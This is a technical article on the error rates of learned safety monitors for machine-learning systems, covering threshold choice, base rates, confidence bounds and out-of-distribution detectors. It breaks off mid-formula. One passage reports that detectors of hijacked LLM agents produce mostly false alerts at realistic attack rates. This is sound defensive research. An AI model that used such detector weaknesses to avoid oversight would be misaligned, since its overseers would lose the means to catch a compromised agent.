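# Error rates of learned safety monitors: false alarms, missed detections and undetected unfamiliar inputs

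## What a monitor's error rates are and how they enter a system's failure rate

A runtime safety monitor watches a machine-learning system in operation and raises an alarm when it classifies the situation as unsafe. The system might be a car that steers by camera, a robot arm, or a language model that writes and runs computer code. Such systems learn their behaviour from examples instead of following a written specification, so nobody can check in advance that they will act safely on every input. A monitor adds protection because its alarm starts a fallback, such as braking the car, stopping the arm, or making the language model wait for a person's approval.

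A monitor can fail to raise an alarm in an unsafe situation, which is a miss, or raise one in a safe situation, which is a false alarm. Designers can usually reduce misses by accepting more false alarms. Whether they should depends on how often hazards arise, how much harm a miss does, and what happens when the fallback starts unnecessarily. Inputs unlike the data from which the system learned, called out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, make the problem harder because they can mislead both the system and its monitor at once.

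Fallbacks have risks too. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) describes the most common fallback as a switch to a simpler controller that doesn't use the doubtful component. Such a controller is hard to build for a machine that depends on cameras, so in practice the fallback is often a human driver or an emergency stop. Handing control to a driver is hazardous when the driver has to react fast, and an emergency stop may be unsafe on a highway.

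### The four outcomes

With an alarm counted as the "positive" result, a monitor's decision has four possible outcomes.

| | The situation is unsafe | The situation is safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | True positive: the fallback starts when the system needs it | False positive (false alarm): the fallback starts for nothing |
| **No alarm** | False negative (miss): the hazard runs its course | True negative: the system carries on |

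The miss rate is the fraction of unsafe situations in which the monitor raises no alarm, and the false alarm rate is the fraction of safe situations in which it raises one. Coverage is one minus the miss rate, measured on the hazards that the monitored system produces. For example, a monitor that is good at detecting stationary obstacles has high coverage for a car that tends to hit them, but may have low coverage for a car that makes other mistakes.

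Both rates depend on what counts as unsafe. Ferreira and colleagues point out that some out-of-distribution inputs are harmless and some familiar-looking inputs lead to errors, so they prefer to score a monitor by whether it catches wrong predictions. Even a wrong prediction may not matter. A car that mistakes a tree for a street lamp drives on as before, while a car that overlooks a pedestrian may kill someone. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) tested an emergency-braking monitor on a simulated car and counted only the crashes it averted as successes. If the monitor detected the obstacle and braked but the car still crashed, they counted a failure. This convention is sensible for a safety calculation, which should count an alarm that comes too late as a miss.

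### Two meanings of calibration

Most learned monitors compute a score and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold. Researchers talk about "calibrating" both the score and the threshold, but the word means something different in each case.

A score is calibrated when it matches a true probability. Of the situations that the monitor gives a 20% chance of being unsafe, about one in five should turn out unsafe. scikit-learn's *Probability calibration*, a chapter in the manual of a machine-learning software library, describes the usual check, which is to sort the predictions into bins and plot the share of positives in each bin against the average predicted probability. A threshold is calibrated when it produces a chosen error rate, such as false alarms on no more than 5% of safe situations. For this, the score need not be a probability, as long as it tends to be higher in unsafe situations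 than in safe ones. Another chapter of the manual, *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, compares the two tasks to estimating the chance of rain and deciding whether to take an umbrella.

To calibrate a threshold, the designer sets aside a calibration set of labelled examples that are not used in training or the final test. The designer tries different thresholds on this set and keeps the one that catches the most hazards while holding false alarms within the target. Because the set is finite, a careful designer adds a margin for sampling error. Conformal calibration is one way to compute this margin, and it is valid when new data resemble the calibration data.

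The target fixes only one of the two error rates. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) monitored a language model that solved mathematics problems step by step, with an alarm meant to signal a wrong solution. They set thresholds for the same false alarm rates on two different scores. At a target near 30%, the monitor caught over 90% of the wrong solutions when the score came from a separate model trained to check reasoning steps, but only about half when it came from the probabilities that the solver had assigned to its own words. The threshold was properly calibrated both times, so the additional misses were due to the weaker score.

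### Choosing the threshold

Lowering the threshold makes alarms more frequent, so misses fall and false alarms rise. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this tradeoff by plotting one point for each threshold, with the false alarm rate on the horizontal axis and coverage on the vertical. The curve runs from the corner where the monitor never raises an alarm (both rates are zero) to the corner where it always does (both rates are one). A score no better than chance produces a straight diagonal between these corners, while a good score produces a curve that climbs steeply at the left. The area under the curve (AUROC) equals the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe situation scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. It is 0.5 for a score no better than chance and 1 for a score that separates safe and unsafe situations perfectly.

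Where on the curve should a monitor operate? de Paula, Mouriño and Domingues (2026), in *Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection*, derive the answer for medical tests, and the argument carries over with a hazard in place of a disease. Let π be the base rate, meaning the share of situations that are unsafe. Let M(c) and F(c) be the miss rate and the false alarm rate at threshold c. The expected cost per situation is

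cost(c) = (cost of a miss) × π × M(c) + (cost of a false alarm) × (1 − π) × F(c)

Now raise the threshold slightly. A few unsafe situations slip below it and become misses, in proportion to u(c), the density of unsafe situations at that score. A few safe situations stop causing alarms, in proportion to s(c), the density of safe situations there. The cost reaches its minimum where the added misses cost exactly as much as the avoided false alarms save:

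u(c) / s(c) = [(cost of a false alarm) × (1 − π)] / [(cost of a miss) × π]

The left side is also the slope of the ROC curve at that threshold. If u(c)/s(c) rises steadily with the score, the equation has at most one solution, which is the best threshold if it exists.

Suppose a monitor gives safe situations an average score of 0 and unsafe ones an average of 3, and both sets of scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Its AUROC is then 0.98, which most developers would welcome.

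| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Base rate | Best threshold | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.7 | 1.2% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 3.0 | 51% | 0.12% |

If a miss becomes ten times as harmful, the best threshold drops and nearly a quarter of safe situations set off an alarm. If hazards instead become a hundred times rarer, with the harm from each error at its original level, the best threshold rises until the monitor misses half of them. Hazards are then so rare that catching more of them would add more harm from false alarms than it would prevent. A designer who finds this unacceptable needs a better score or a fallback that does less harm when triggered needlessly, because no other threshold will do better.

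Many practitioners skip the calculation and use the Youden index, which picks the threshold with the highest sum of coverage and true negative rate. This sets the right side of the equation to one, as if both errors had the same cost and hazards were present half the time. For COVID-19 antibody tests, de Paula and colleagues found that the cost-based threshold cut the estimated cost of errors by up to 63% compared with Youden's when the two errors had unequal costs.

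With a score that is a calibrated probability the rule becomes simpler, since the probability already contains the base rate. The monitor should raise an alarm whenever the probability of an unsafe situation exceeds

(cost of a false alarm) / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

*Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023), a study of fairness in automated decisions, includes an example in which a false negative is three times as bad as a false positive. The threshold is then one quarter, instead of the one half that would apply if both errors were equally bad. Both forms of the rule need the base rate from real operation. De Paula and colleagues warn against estimating a disease's prevalence from a study that recruited fixed numbers of patients and healthy people. Estimating the base rate of hazards from a test set that contains unusually many of them would be a similar mistake.

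### Why most alarms are false when hazards are rare

Take a monitor with a miss rate of 1% and a false alarm rate of 1%, and let it see 100,000 situations of which 100 are unsafe. It catches 99 of the 100. It also raises an alarm on 1% of the 99,900 safe situations, which makes 999 false alarms. Ten alarms in eleven are false, although the monitor is right 99% of the time on safe and unsafe situations alike. The safe situations outnumber the unsafe ones so heavily that a small share of them swamps nearly all of the hazards. In general, the share of alarms that are true, called precision, is

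precision = (π × coverage) / (π × coverage + (1 − π) × false alarm rate)

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked this out for programs that search a computer's activity records for break-ins. Axelsson assumed a small installation with a million records a day and two break-ins, each leaving traces in ten records, so that two records in 100,000 were suspicious. Even a detector that caught every break-in needed a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 100 false alarms a day, the share of real alarms fell to about 2%. Axelsson believed, without measuring it, that a security officer would soon learn to ignore such a detector, which is one way false alarms can lead to missed break-ins.

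The effect is just as strong in current AI systems. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested detectors that check the record of an AI agent's software tool calls for signs that an attacker has taken over the agent. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, but at an attack rate of 2% it produced 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Its precision, the share of alerts that were true, ranged from 0.039 to 0.117 depending only on how many of the safe sessions resembled attacks. Abbasi and colleagues also audited eleven earlier evaluations, in which attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. None of the eleven varied that share. A prospective user can learn almost nothing from precision on such a test set about precision in deployment, where hijacks are likely to be rare. The miss rate and the false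 alarm rate transfer better, because the first is calculated only from attacks and the second only from safe sessions, but they transfer only if the attacks and safe sessions in deployment are of the same kind as those in the test.

### How far to trust a measured rate

A monitor that caught all 50 hazards in a test has a measured miss rate of zero. Its true miss rate could still be several per cent. If the true rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no misses in n unsafe cases is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit of the exact one-sided 95% binomial interval is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

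(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 50 cases without a miss, the limit is 5.8%. A 1% limit requires 299 such cases, because 0.99^298 is slightly above 0.05 and 0.99^299 is below it. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the same formula for small clinical trials in which no patient has a side effect. If the monitor misses some cases, the limit is the value of p at which the chance of seeing that many misses or fewer is 5%. With one miss, a 1% limit requires 473 cases instead of 299.

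The rule of three approximates the formula for zero misses as 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Drug regulators use the rule for side effects that never appeared in trials, and it also applies to subgroups of patients, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of evidence on drug safety. It applies to subgroups of a monitor's test hazards too. If only 20 of 299 test hazards occurred at night and the monitor missed none of the 299, the upper limit on its miss rate is 1% overall but about 14% at night.

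The interval accounts only for sampling error. It is valid only if the designer fixed the threshold before the test and the test hazards resemble those of real operation. Inputs outside the tested scope need a separate allowance. The cases must also be independent, and three hundred video frames of one pedestrian are much closer to one case than to three hundred.

Collecting enough unsafe cases can be the hardest part. If unsafe situations arise once in 1,000 hours, 299 of them take about 299,000 hours to appear, or 34 years of continuous operation by one machine. Developers therefore stage hazards on a test track or simulate them, and the 1% limit then applies to staged or simulated hazards. False alarms are much easier to measure, because ordinary operation consists mostly of safe situations.

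### The hazard rate of the whole system

The hazard rate of a system is the expected number of dangerous events per hour, per kilometre or per demand. A monitored system can reach a dangerous event through a miss or through a needless fallback, and the two contributions add up:

hazard rate = (rate of unsafe situations × miss rate) + (rate of false alarms × chance that the fallback itself does harm)

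Suppose a machine gets into 0.001 unsafe situations an hour and its monitor misses 1% of them. Misses then contribute 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001 dangerous events an hour. Suppose also that the monitor raises 0.1 false alarms an hour, each causing a needless stop, and that one such stop in 10,000 does harm. False alarms then contribute 0.1 × 0.0001 = 0.00001 dangerous events an hour, as many as misses do. The total is 0.00002 an hour, or one dangerous event in 50,000 hours.

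Without the monitor, every unsafe situation would lead to a dangerous event, and the machine would have one every 1,000 hours. The monitor makes the machine fifty times safer, even though it raises about a hundred false alarms for each true one. A monitor with many false alarms can still be a good one, as long as stops are nearly harmless and nobody switches it off.

A lower alarm threshold can still make the machine more dangerous, even though the monitor misses fewer hazards. Suppose it halves the miss rate to 0.5% and triples false alarms to 0.3 an hour. Misses then contribute 0.000005 dangerous events an hour and false alarms 0.00003, so the total rises from 0.00002 to 0.000035. Even if the monitor never missed anything, needless stops would still cause 0.00003 dangerous events an hour. The formula is the earlier cost rule in another form, with a miss counted as one dangerous event and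 a false alarm as one ten-thousandth of one. If the monitor gives a calibrated probability, the machine should stop whenever the chance of an unsafe situation exceeds about 1 in 10,000. Counting lost time and annoyed passengers as further harms of a false alarm raises that threshold.

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes three measures that fit this calculation. Safety gain is the reduction in hazard from adding the monitor, here from 0.001 to 0.00002 an hour. Residual hazard is the hazard that remains, 0.00002 an hour. Availability cost is the performance lost to the monitor. The hazard rate leaves out this loss, so even a car that never drives would have a very low one.

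False alarms can cause accidents when they trigger hard braking, which Terrosi and colleagues note has often led to rear-end collisions in road tests of some autonomous vehicles. Their own simulation leaves out such collisions, as do many evaluations that count only misses. For the miss term, engineers can estimate the rate of unsafe situations and the miss rate separately, which takes far less testing than the roughly 150,000 event-free hours needed to demonstrate a rate below 0.00002 directly. But a change to the watched system can change the kinds of hazard it produces, so multiplying an old miss rate by a new rate of unsafe situations may not give the failure rate of any real system.

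Engineers already kept separate figures for the two kinds of failure in industrial trip systems, which shut down a plant when, for example, the pressure gets too high. Liu and Rausand, in *Proof testing of safety-instrumented systems*, define a dangerous undetected failure as one that automatic self-tests do not reveal, so it persists until someone tests the equipment by hand. A spurious trip is a shutdown when nothing in the process required one. Lundteigen and Rausand (2008), in *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry*, list its consequences as lost production, stress on equipment and hazards while the plant recovers. The lecture slides *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* explain that the standard IEC 61508 classes spurious trips as safe failures, whereas IEC 61511 requires designers to estimate how often they will occur. The slides also show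 how redundancy can make dangerous failures less likely but spurious trips more likely. Two shutdown valves in series can still close the pipe if one sticks open, but either can close it needlessly. The analogy with learned monitors is limited because a dangerous undetected failure is a hidden fault in the equipment, whereas a learned monitor can miss a hazard without any such fault.

### Rates per frame, per episode and per hour

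The "rate of false alarms" in the system formula is a number per hour, while the false alarm rate defined earlier is a share of safe situations. Converting the share into an hourly number requires knowing how many safe situations occur in an hour, which depends on what counts as one situation. A camera that delivers ten frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour. If a monitor raised false alarms on 0.1% of them independently, it would stop the machine 36 times an hour. To match the worked example's rate of 0.1 per hour, it would have to raise fewer than three false alarms per million frames.

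A monitor's error rates over a whole episode, such as a trip or a conversation, differ from its error rates at each step. Schirmer and colleagues count a false alarm if the monitor flags a safe sequence at any step. With a 0.1% chance at each of 100 independent steps, the chance for the sequence is 1 − 0.999^100, or 9.5%. More steps can lower the miss rate, because one alarm in time is enough. If frames were independent, a monitor that misses a pedestrian in half of all frames would almost never miss the same pedestrian in 20 consecutive frames. But neighbouring frames look alike, so whatever hid the pedestrian in one probably does so in the next. The miss rate per episode could therefore lie anywhere between nearly zero and one half, and only a test on whole episodes can measure it.

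Designers who calibrate a monitor in one unit and operate it in another can miss their target. *ConfGuard* (2026) describes a monitor for AI agents that plan machine maintenance. Its target was false alarms on at most 5% of a healthy machine's time windows. When the researchers set the threshold by treating each window separately, the false-alarm rate averaged 9.8% on fleets that ran until the machines failed. When they calibrated on each machine's whole history, the rate stayed below 5%, provided the calibration fleet came from the same conditions as the fleet in service.

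Published figures often mix units, which is not in itself a mistake. In the simulated car of Terrosi and colleagues, a false alarm could occur at any moment of a run but a crash only once per run, so coverage is a share of crashes and the false alarm rate is a share of moments. To use both in the system formula, one must first convert the false alarm rate to false alarms per hour, counting a burst of alarms that causes one stop as one. Dividing the formula's hourly result by the average speed gives a rate per kilometre. At 50 kilometres an hour, 0.00002 dangerous events an hour is 0.0000004 per kilometre, or one in 2.5 million kilometres.

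## Out-of-distribution detectors tested on image classifiers

An image classifier sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes, such as types of traffic sign. It assigns one of these classes even to a picture that belongs to none of them. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is a runtime monitor for such pictures, and it gives each new picture a score for how much it differs from the training images. Image classifiers are well suited to testing these detectors because public datasets contain many familiar and unfamiliar pictures.

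### How a detector scores an image

The simplest score comes from the classifier's own output. The classifier computes one number z for each of its K classes, and the softmax function turns these numbers into positive values that add up to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

The maximum softmax probability is the highest probability the classifier assigns to any class, and it serves as the classifier's confidence in its answer. With three classes and outputs of 5, 1 and 0, the confidence is 0.98. With outputs of 2, 1 and 1, it is 0.58, and a monitor might raise an alarm. The score's weakness is that softmax only compares the classes with one another. Outputs of 1, −3 and −4 also give a confidence of 0.98, although all three are lower than in the first example and perhaps no class fits the picture well. A variant, the energy score, keeps this difference because it uses the logarithm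 of the sum of the outputs' exponentials, which is 5.0 in the first example and 1.0 in the last.

Other detectors look inside the classifier. Its inner layers turn a picture into a list of numbers, called features, from which the last layer computes the outputs. The detector stores the average features μ_c of the training images in each class c, and a covariance matrix Σ that describes how features vary within classes. For a new picture with features φ, it computes the squared Mahalanobis distance to each class,

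d_c = (φ − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − μ_c)

and takes the smallest as the score. The matrix gives more weight to deviations in directions where training images hardly vary. If one feature has a standard deviation of 1 and another, independent of it, has 0.1, a deviation of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the distance in the first and 25 in the second. A cruder method, Outside-the-Box, draws the smallest boxes that contain the training features and raises an alarm when a new picture falls outside them.

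A third approach needs no access to the classifier. A separate network, often an autoencoder, learns to compress and rebuild training images. It tends to rebuild unfamiliar images badly, so the difference between the original and the copy can be used to score how unfamiliar an image is, as in one pedestrian braking system. Because this score is computed without the classifier, it does not directly show which images the classifier gets wrong.

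### What AUROC and FPR95 measure

Most researchers test detectors on OpenOOD, a benchmark that pairs familiar images with several sets of unfamiliar ones. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) lists the pairings. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the "near" sets include CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of other things, and the "far" sets include handwritten digits and house numbers.

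The benchmark reports AUROC, which here measures how well the score separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones. Many papers also report FPR95, which is easy to mistake for a false alarm rate. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) defines it as the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate for familiar images is 95%. "Positive" here means that the detector accepts an image as familiar, so a false positive is an unfamiliar image that it lets through, which a safety monitor would count as a missed detection. An FPR95 of 60% means that a monitor with false alarms on 5% of familiar images misses 60% of unfamiliar ones.

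Other authors count the alarm as positive, so their false positive rate is the false alarm rate. Readers have to check each paper's convention before comparing numbers, although AUROC is the same under both. Under either convention, a miss in these tests is any unfamiliar image that raises no alarm, whether or not it would have led to harm.

### From the 2021 benchmark to current results

An early comparison, *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021), gave discouraging results. It tested a reconstruction monitor, the Outside-the-Box monitor and ODIN, which uses a modified softmax confidence. The classifier was LeNet, a small network with about 100,000 parameters, trained on German traffic signs or CIFAR-10. The researchers built 79 test sets containing new classes, noise, severe sensor failures, changes such as fog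 and rotation, or images altered to deceive the classifier.

Ferreira and colleagues graded the monitors mainly with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a monitor that is always right, 0 for a random one and −1 for one that is always wrong. With Belgian traffic signs as the unfamiliar images, Outside-the-Box missed 11% of them but raised false alarms on 61% of the German signs, for a coefficient of 0.23. ODIN missed almost none but raised false alarms on 99%, for a coefficient of 0.03. Some results were better, such as the reconstruction monitor's coefficient of 0.81 on signs in heavy snow, with no false alarms and 29% misses. Overall, they concluded that the monitors were no more accurate than a random one.

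The monitors did poorly partly because of their thresholds. The reconstruction monitor raised an alarm when an image's error exceeded the average error on training images of its class. About half of familiar images can be expected to exceed such an average, and the monitor's false alarm rates in the tests with new classes were between 50% and 63%. A poor coefficient computed at a single threshold can result from a bad score or a bad threshold, so the benchmark is stronger evidence against these monitors as configured than against their scores.

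Results from 2026 are much better for far inputs but still poor for many near ones. The two methods in the table use CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, and compare each image with text describing things outside the known classes. The familiar images come from ImageNet-1K, which has a thousand classes.

| Method | Unfamiliar images | Miss rate at 5% false alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
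| *TINS* (2026) | SSB-hard (near) | 61.7% | 0.81 |
| *TINS* | iNaturalist (far) | 0.2% | 0.999 |
| *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) | NINCO (near) | 60.9% | 0.84 |
| *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* | Textures (far) | 18.2% | 0.97 |

A detector can thus have an AUROC above 0.8 and still miss three in five unfamiliar images. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set, however, *TINS* reduced the average miss rate on near images to 33.4%, from 62.5% for an earlier method, and on far images to 2.9%, from 20.0%.

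A false alarm rate of 5% would also be too high for many machines that check every camera frame. On *ICONIC-444* (2026), a dataset of 3.1 million images, lowering one detector's false alarm rate from 5% to 1% raised its average miss rate from 36% to 55% on near images and from 20% to 37% on far images. The miss rate on the most extreme images stayed at zero.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

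Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argued in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that even a perfect OOD detector would not make a classifier safe, because a monitor's real job is to catch wrong predictions. They paired each of three sets of familiar images with nine sets of unfamiliar ones. Three of the nine contained new classes, three had altered brightness, blur or coarse pixels, and three contained adversarial images, which are changed slightly to make the classifier fail. With two network designs, this gave 54 tests.

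The researchers knew which images were unfamiliar, so they simulated a detector that flagged exactly those images and counted how many of the classifier's errors it caught. Across the 18 tests with new classes, it caught a median of less than 93% of the errors. The share was lower for altered and adversarial images. All the missed errors were on familiar images, which a perfect OOD detector accepts by definition.

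The 7% figure depends on how many unfamiliar images the test contains. One of their classifiers was right on 93.7% of familiar images on CIFAR-10. If a classifier with that accuracy is always wrong on new classes, a test with 10,000 images of each kind produces 630 errors on familiar images and 10,000 on unfamiliar ones. The perfect detector flags only the unfamiliar images, so it misses 6% of all errors. If only 100 of 10,000 images in service show new classes, the classifier makes about 624 errors on familiar images and 100 on unfamiliar ones, and the same detector misses 86% of all errors. Where unfamiliar inputs are rare, most errors may be of a kind that OOD detection isn't designed to find.

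Conversely, a detector can reject unfamiliar images that the classifier labels correctly. At one level of added brightness, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 94% to 80%. A detector that flagged all these brightened images would discard four correct predictions for every wrong one. At the strongest level, accuracy was 38%, and flagging every image would seem more reasonable. Guérin and colleagues saw no objective point between these levels at which images become out of distribution.

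They also compared six real detectors and found that the ranking changed with the task. Outside-the-Box, for example, caught the largest share of the classifier's errors but was not the best at detecting unfamiliar images. They propose keeping the detectors and the unfamiliar test images but judging each alarm by whether the classifier was wrong. Fitting a monitor only to training images that the classifier gets right raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision.

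A wrong output from a machine's controller may do no harm. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, trained a small neural network to balance a pole on a simulated cart. They then changed the gravity, the pole's length or its mass, and ran 100 simulations for each setting. A run was safe if the pole stayed within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of its starting point for 20 time steps. In many settings the cart's movements became very unlike those in training, yet the pole stayed up. The controller coped with changes in mass on average, but did worse under stronger gravity and at some pole lengths. An OOD alarm would have interrupted many safe runs. Their monitor instead predicts the machine's path over the next few moments and raises an alarm if that path would break the safety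 rule. The method assumes that the monitor knows the machine's state and the position of obstacles without error, which may not hold for a camera-based system.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

The three measures from *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* make the choice of target explicit. They compare the system without its monitor, the system with it, and an ideal system whose perception is always right. For each input, the evaluator assigns every version one number for the safety of what follows and another for the progress of its mission. Then

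safety gain = average of (safety with the monitor − safety without it)

residual hazard = average of (safety with ideal perception − safety with the monitor)

availability cost = average of (progress without the monitor − progress with it)

For a plain classifier, safety can be set to 0 when the monitor accepts a wrong prediction and 1 otherwise, and progress to 0 when the monitor discards a correct prediction and 1 otherwise. Suppose a classifier gets 200 of 1,000 images wrong, and its monitor raises an alarm on 120 of these errors and on 160 of the 800 correct predictions. The safety gain is 120/1,000 = 0.12, the residual hazard is 80/1,000 = 0.08, and the availability cost is 160/1,000 = 0.16. The safety gain and residual hazard add up to the classifier's error rate, 0.20. Dividing each of them by that error rate gives a coverage of 0.12/0.20 = 60% and a miss rate of 0.08/0.20 = 40%. Dividing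 the availability cost by the share of correct predictions gives a false alarm rate of 0.16/0.80 = 20%.

In published results on CIFAR-10 images with altered brightness, a monitor that used the classifier's own features had a safety gain of 0.074, a residual hazard of 0.251 and an availability cost of 0.154. The same division gives 23% coverage and a 23% false alarm rate, so this monitor did no better than a random alarm. A monitor based on an autoencoder had figures of 0.184, 0.140 and 0.304, which give 57% coverage and a 45% false alarm rate.

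Changing the definition of safety can reverse the verdict on a monitor. The researchers also tested a simulated car with a pedestrian detector, a braking system and a monitor in 53 runs with various image faults. Measured frame by frame, the monitor looked good, with a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of 0.065. The researchers then measured collisions and driving time. Without the monitor, the car would have hit the pedestrian in 15% of the runs. The monitor prevented half of these collisions but reduced availability by 80%, because a single alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run.

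In a third example, a drone had to choose a place for an emergency landing. Rejecting a good site could leave it with only worse ones, so a false alarm reduced safety as well as availability. The safety gain on some images was negative.

### Why a measured miss rate does not carry over to unknown inputs

In service, a detector will meet unfamiliar images that its testers did not choose. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured how much this matters for detectors that learn from examples of unfamiliar images. The usual test fits and grades such a detector on different images from the same unfamiliar dataset. For a detector fitted to the features of a CIFAR-100 classifier, this gave an average AUROC of 0.945. When Lee and Kang fitted it on other unfamiliar datasets and graded it on one it had never seen, the average fell to 0.747, below the 0.808 of a score that needed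 no fitting. The detector had largely learned to recognise particular datasets. On ImageNet the drop was smaller, from 0.989 to 0.917, and the fitted detector still did better than the unfitted score.

Tuning a single constant on the benchmark's designated validation set caused no such drop. But a detector that avoids the drop still has no single miss rate. The rate for *TINS* ranged from 0.2% to 62%.

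The difficulty has a theoretical basis. Some methods in ordinary machine learning are guaranteed, for every possible source of data, to learn a rule nearly as good as the best of its type if given enough examples. Fang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that OOD detection has no guarantee this general. A detector is trained only on familiar examples but has to work for unfamiliar ones that could come from anywhere. If the two kinds overlap, so that the same image could be either, no rule can always be right.

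Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that the problem can remain even when familiar and unfamiliar images don't overlap. If training images are points on a line, a new image may fall in a gap between two of them. The gap may contain familiar images that the training set happened to miss, or it may contain unfamiliar ones. The training images are consistent with both possibilities, so the detector has to treat the new image the same way in each case and will be wrong in one. More training images narrow the gaps, but if familiar and unfamiliar images can alternate at any scale, no fixed number of training images is enough.

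Defenders of OOD detection can reasonably reply, using the same theory, that reliable detection is possible if every unfamiliar image lies farther than some distance τ from every familiar one. A detector can then accept any image within τ of a training image and raise an alarm on all others. It never misses an unfamiliar image, and its false alarms become rarer as the training set grows. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data have such favourable properties, which would fit the low miss rates on far images. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), an extended version of the paper by Fang and colleagues, likewise notes that some conditions behind the impossibility results may not hold in practice. Defenders can also argue that an alarm on an unfamiliar image is justified even if the prediction is right, because the classifier's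 test accuracy is no evidence about images of that kind.

The reply works only where the gap exists, and it may not exist for near inputs. The reply can also depend on a huge training set. Covering a square ten times as wide as τ takes a few dozen well-placed examples, but covering a region of the same width in ten dimensions takes billions. Detectors need fewer examples when they measure distance between features instead of raw images, but a classifier learns features that separate its own classes, and these may not separate familiar from unfamiliar images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that neither a large feature distance nor an uncertain prediction is the same as being out of distribution, and that larger models and more data do not remove the resulting errors. OOD detection is therefore easiest to defend as protection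 against grossly unfamiliar inputs, with a separate allowance in the system's failure rate for the unfamiliar inputs it misses.

### Why the false alarm rate drifts

The false alarm rate can also be wrong from the first day, even though a designer has plenty of familiar images on which to measure it. In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (July 2026), Balachandran set thresholds on training data for a false alarm rate of 10%. On new data from the same classes, the rate averaged 19.4% across 96 combinations of network and data, which included text and scanned documents. The average for each family of networks ranged from 13% to 22%.

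The cause was that the features of new examples differed from those of training examples, even though both belonged to familiar classes. The features varied by different amounts in the two groups, and the new examples tended to get higher scores. Correcting for a shift in the average features closed none of the gap, while correcting both the average and the variance closed about 75% of it. A threshold set on held-out familiar data gave the intended false alarm rate of 10.0%.

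A designer can avoid this error by calibrating on data that was not used in training. Balachandran replies that a real deployment has only training data to calibrate on. Even when held-out data is available, it becomes outdated, because a new camera, a different season or a dirty lens can change the scores of familiar images. The designer then needs a way to reset the threshold during operation.

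### Adjusting the threshold in operation

*ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) describes a system in which an expert labels every image that sets off an alarm, plus a random sample of those that don't. The system bounds the miss rate, which fixed thresholds leave uncontrolled. When CIFAR-10 is the familiar set and false alarms are fixed at 5%, the miss rate on the OpenOOD benchmark ranges from 32% to 91%.

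The system uses the random sample to estimate how many unfamiliar images the monitor misses. Suppose 1,000 images include 200 unfamiliar ones, of which the monitor flags 190 and misses 10. If experts check one in five of the images that raised no alarm, they will find about two of the ten. Each counts as five because only one in five was checked, so the estimated miss rate is 10/200 = 5%. The system adds a margin for sampling error to this estimate. Among the thresholds that keep the total within the target, it picks the one with the fewest false alarms. It also periodically uses the labelled images to train a better score.

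At first the system flags everything, because it has too few unfamiliar examples to justify any other threshold. In tests where the kind of unfamiliar image did not change, it then kept the miss rate below 5%. In some of these tests, retraining the score rather than adjusting only the threshold increased the share of familiar images accepted by more than 40%. When the researchers switched halfway through from unfamiliar images that were very different from the familiar ones to images that were more similar, the miss rate exceeded the target until the system had adapted.

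The mathematical guarantee assumes correct labels and an unchanging source of unfamiliar images. It applies to a more cautious version of the system than the one tested, which used a smaller, hand-tuned margin. The guarantee also does not bound the false alarm rate, which the system estimates from its original familiar images. If familiar images change, that estimate will be out of date, although the experts would notice the increase in false alarms.

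A moving machine can sometimes label its own predictions by waiting to see what happens. Lin and colleagues use this in a method called adaptive conformal prediction. Their monitor predicts a range for the machine's future safety margin and later checks whether the true margin fell inside. If δ is the target share of failures, such as 10%, the monitor updates its working level δ_t by

δ_(t+1) = δ_t + γ(δ − e_t)

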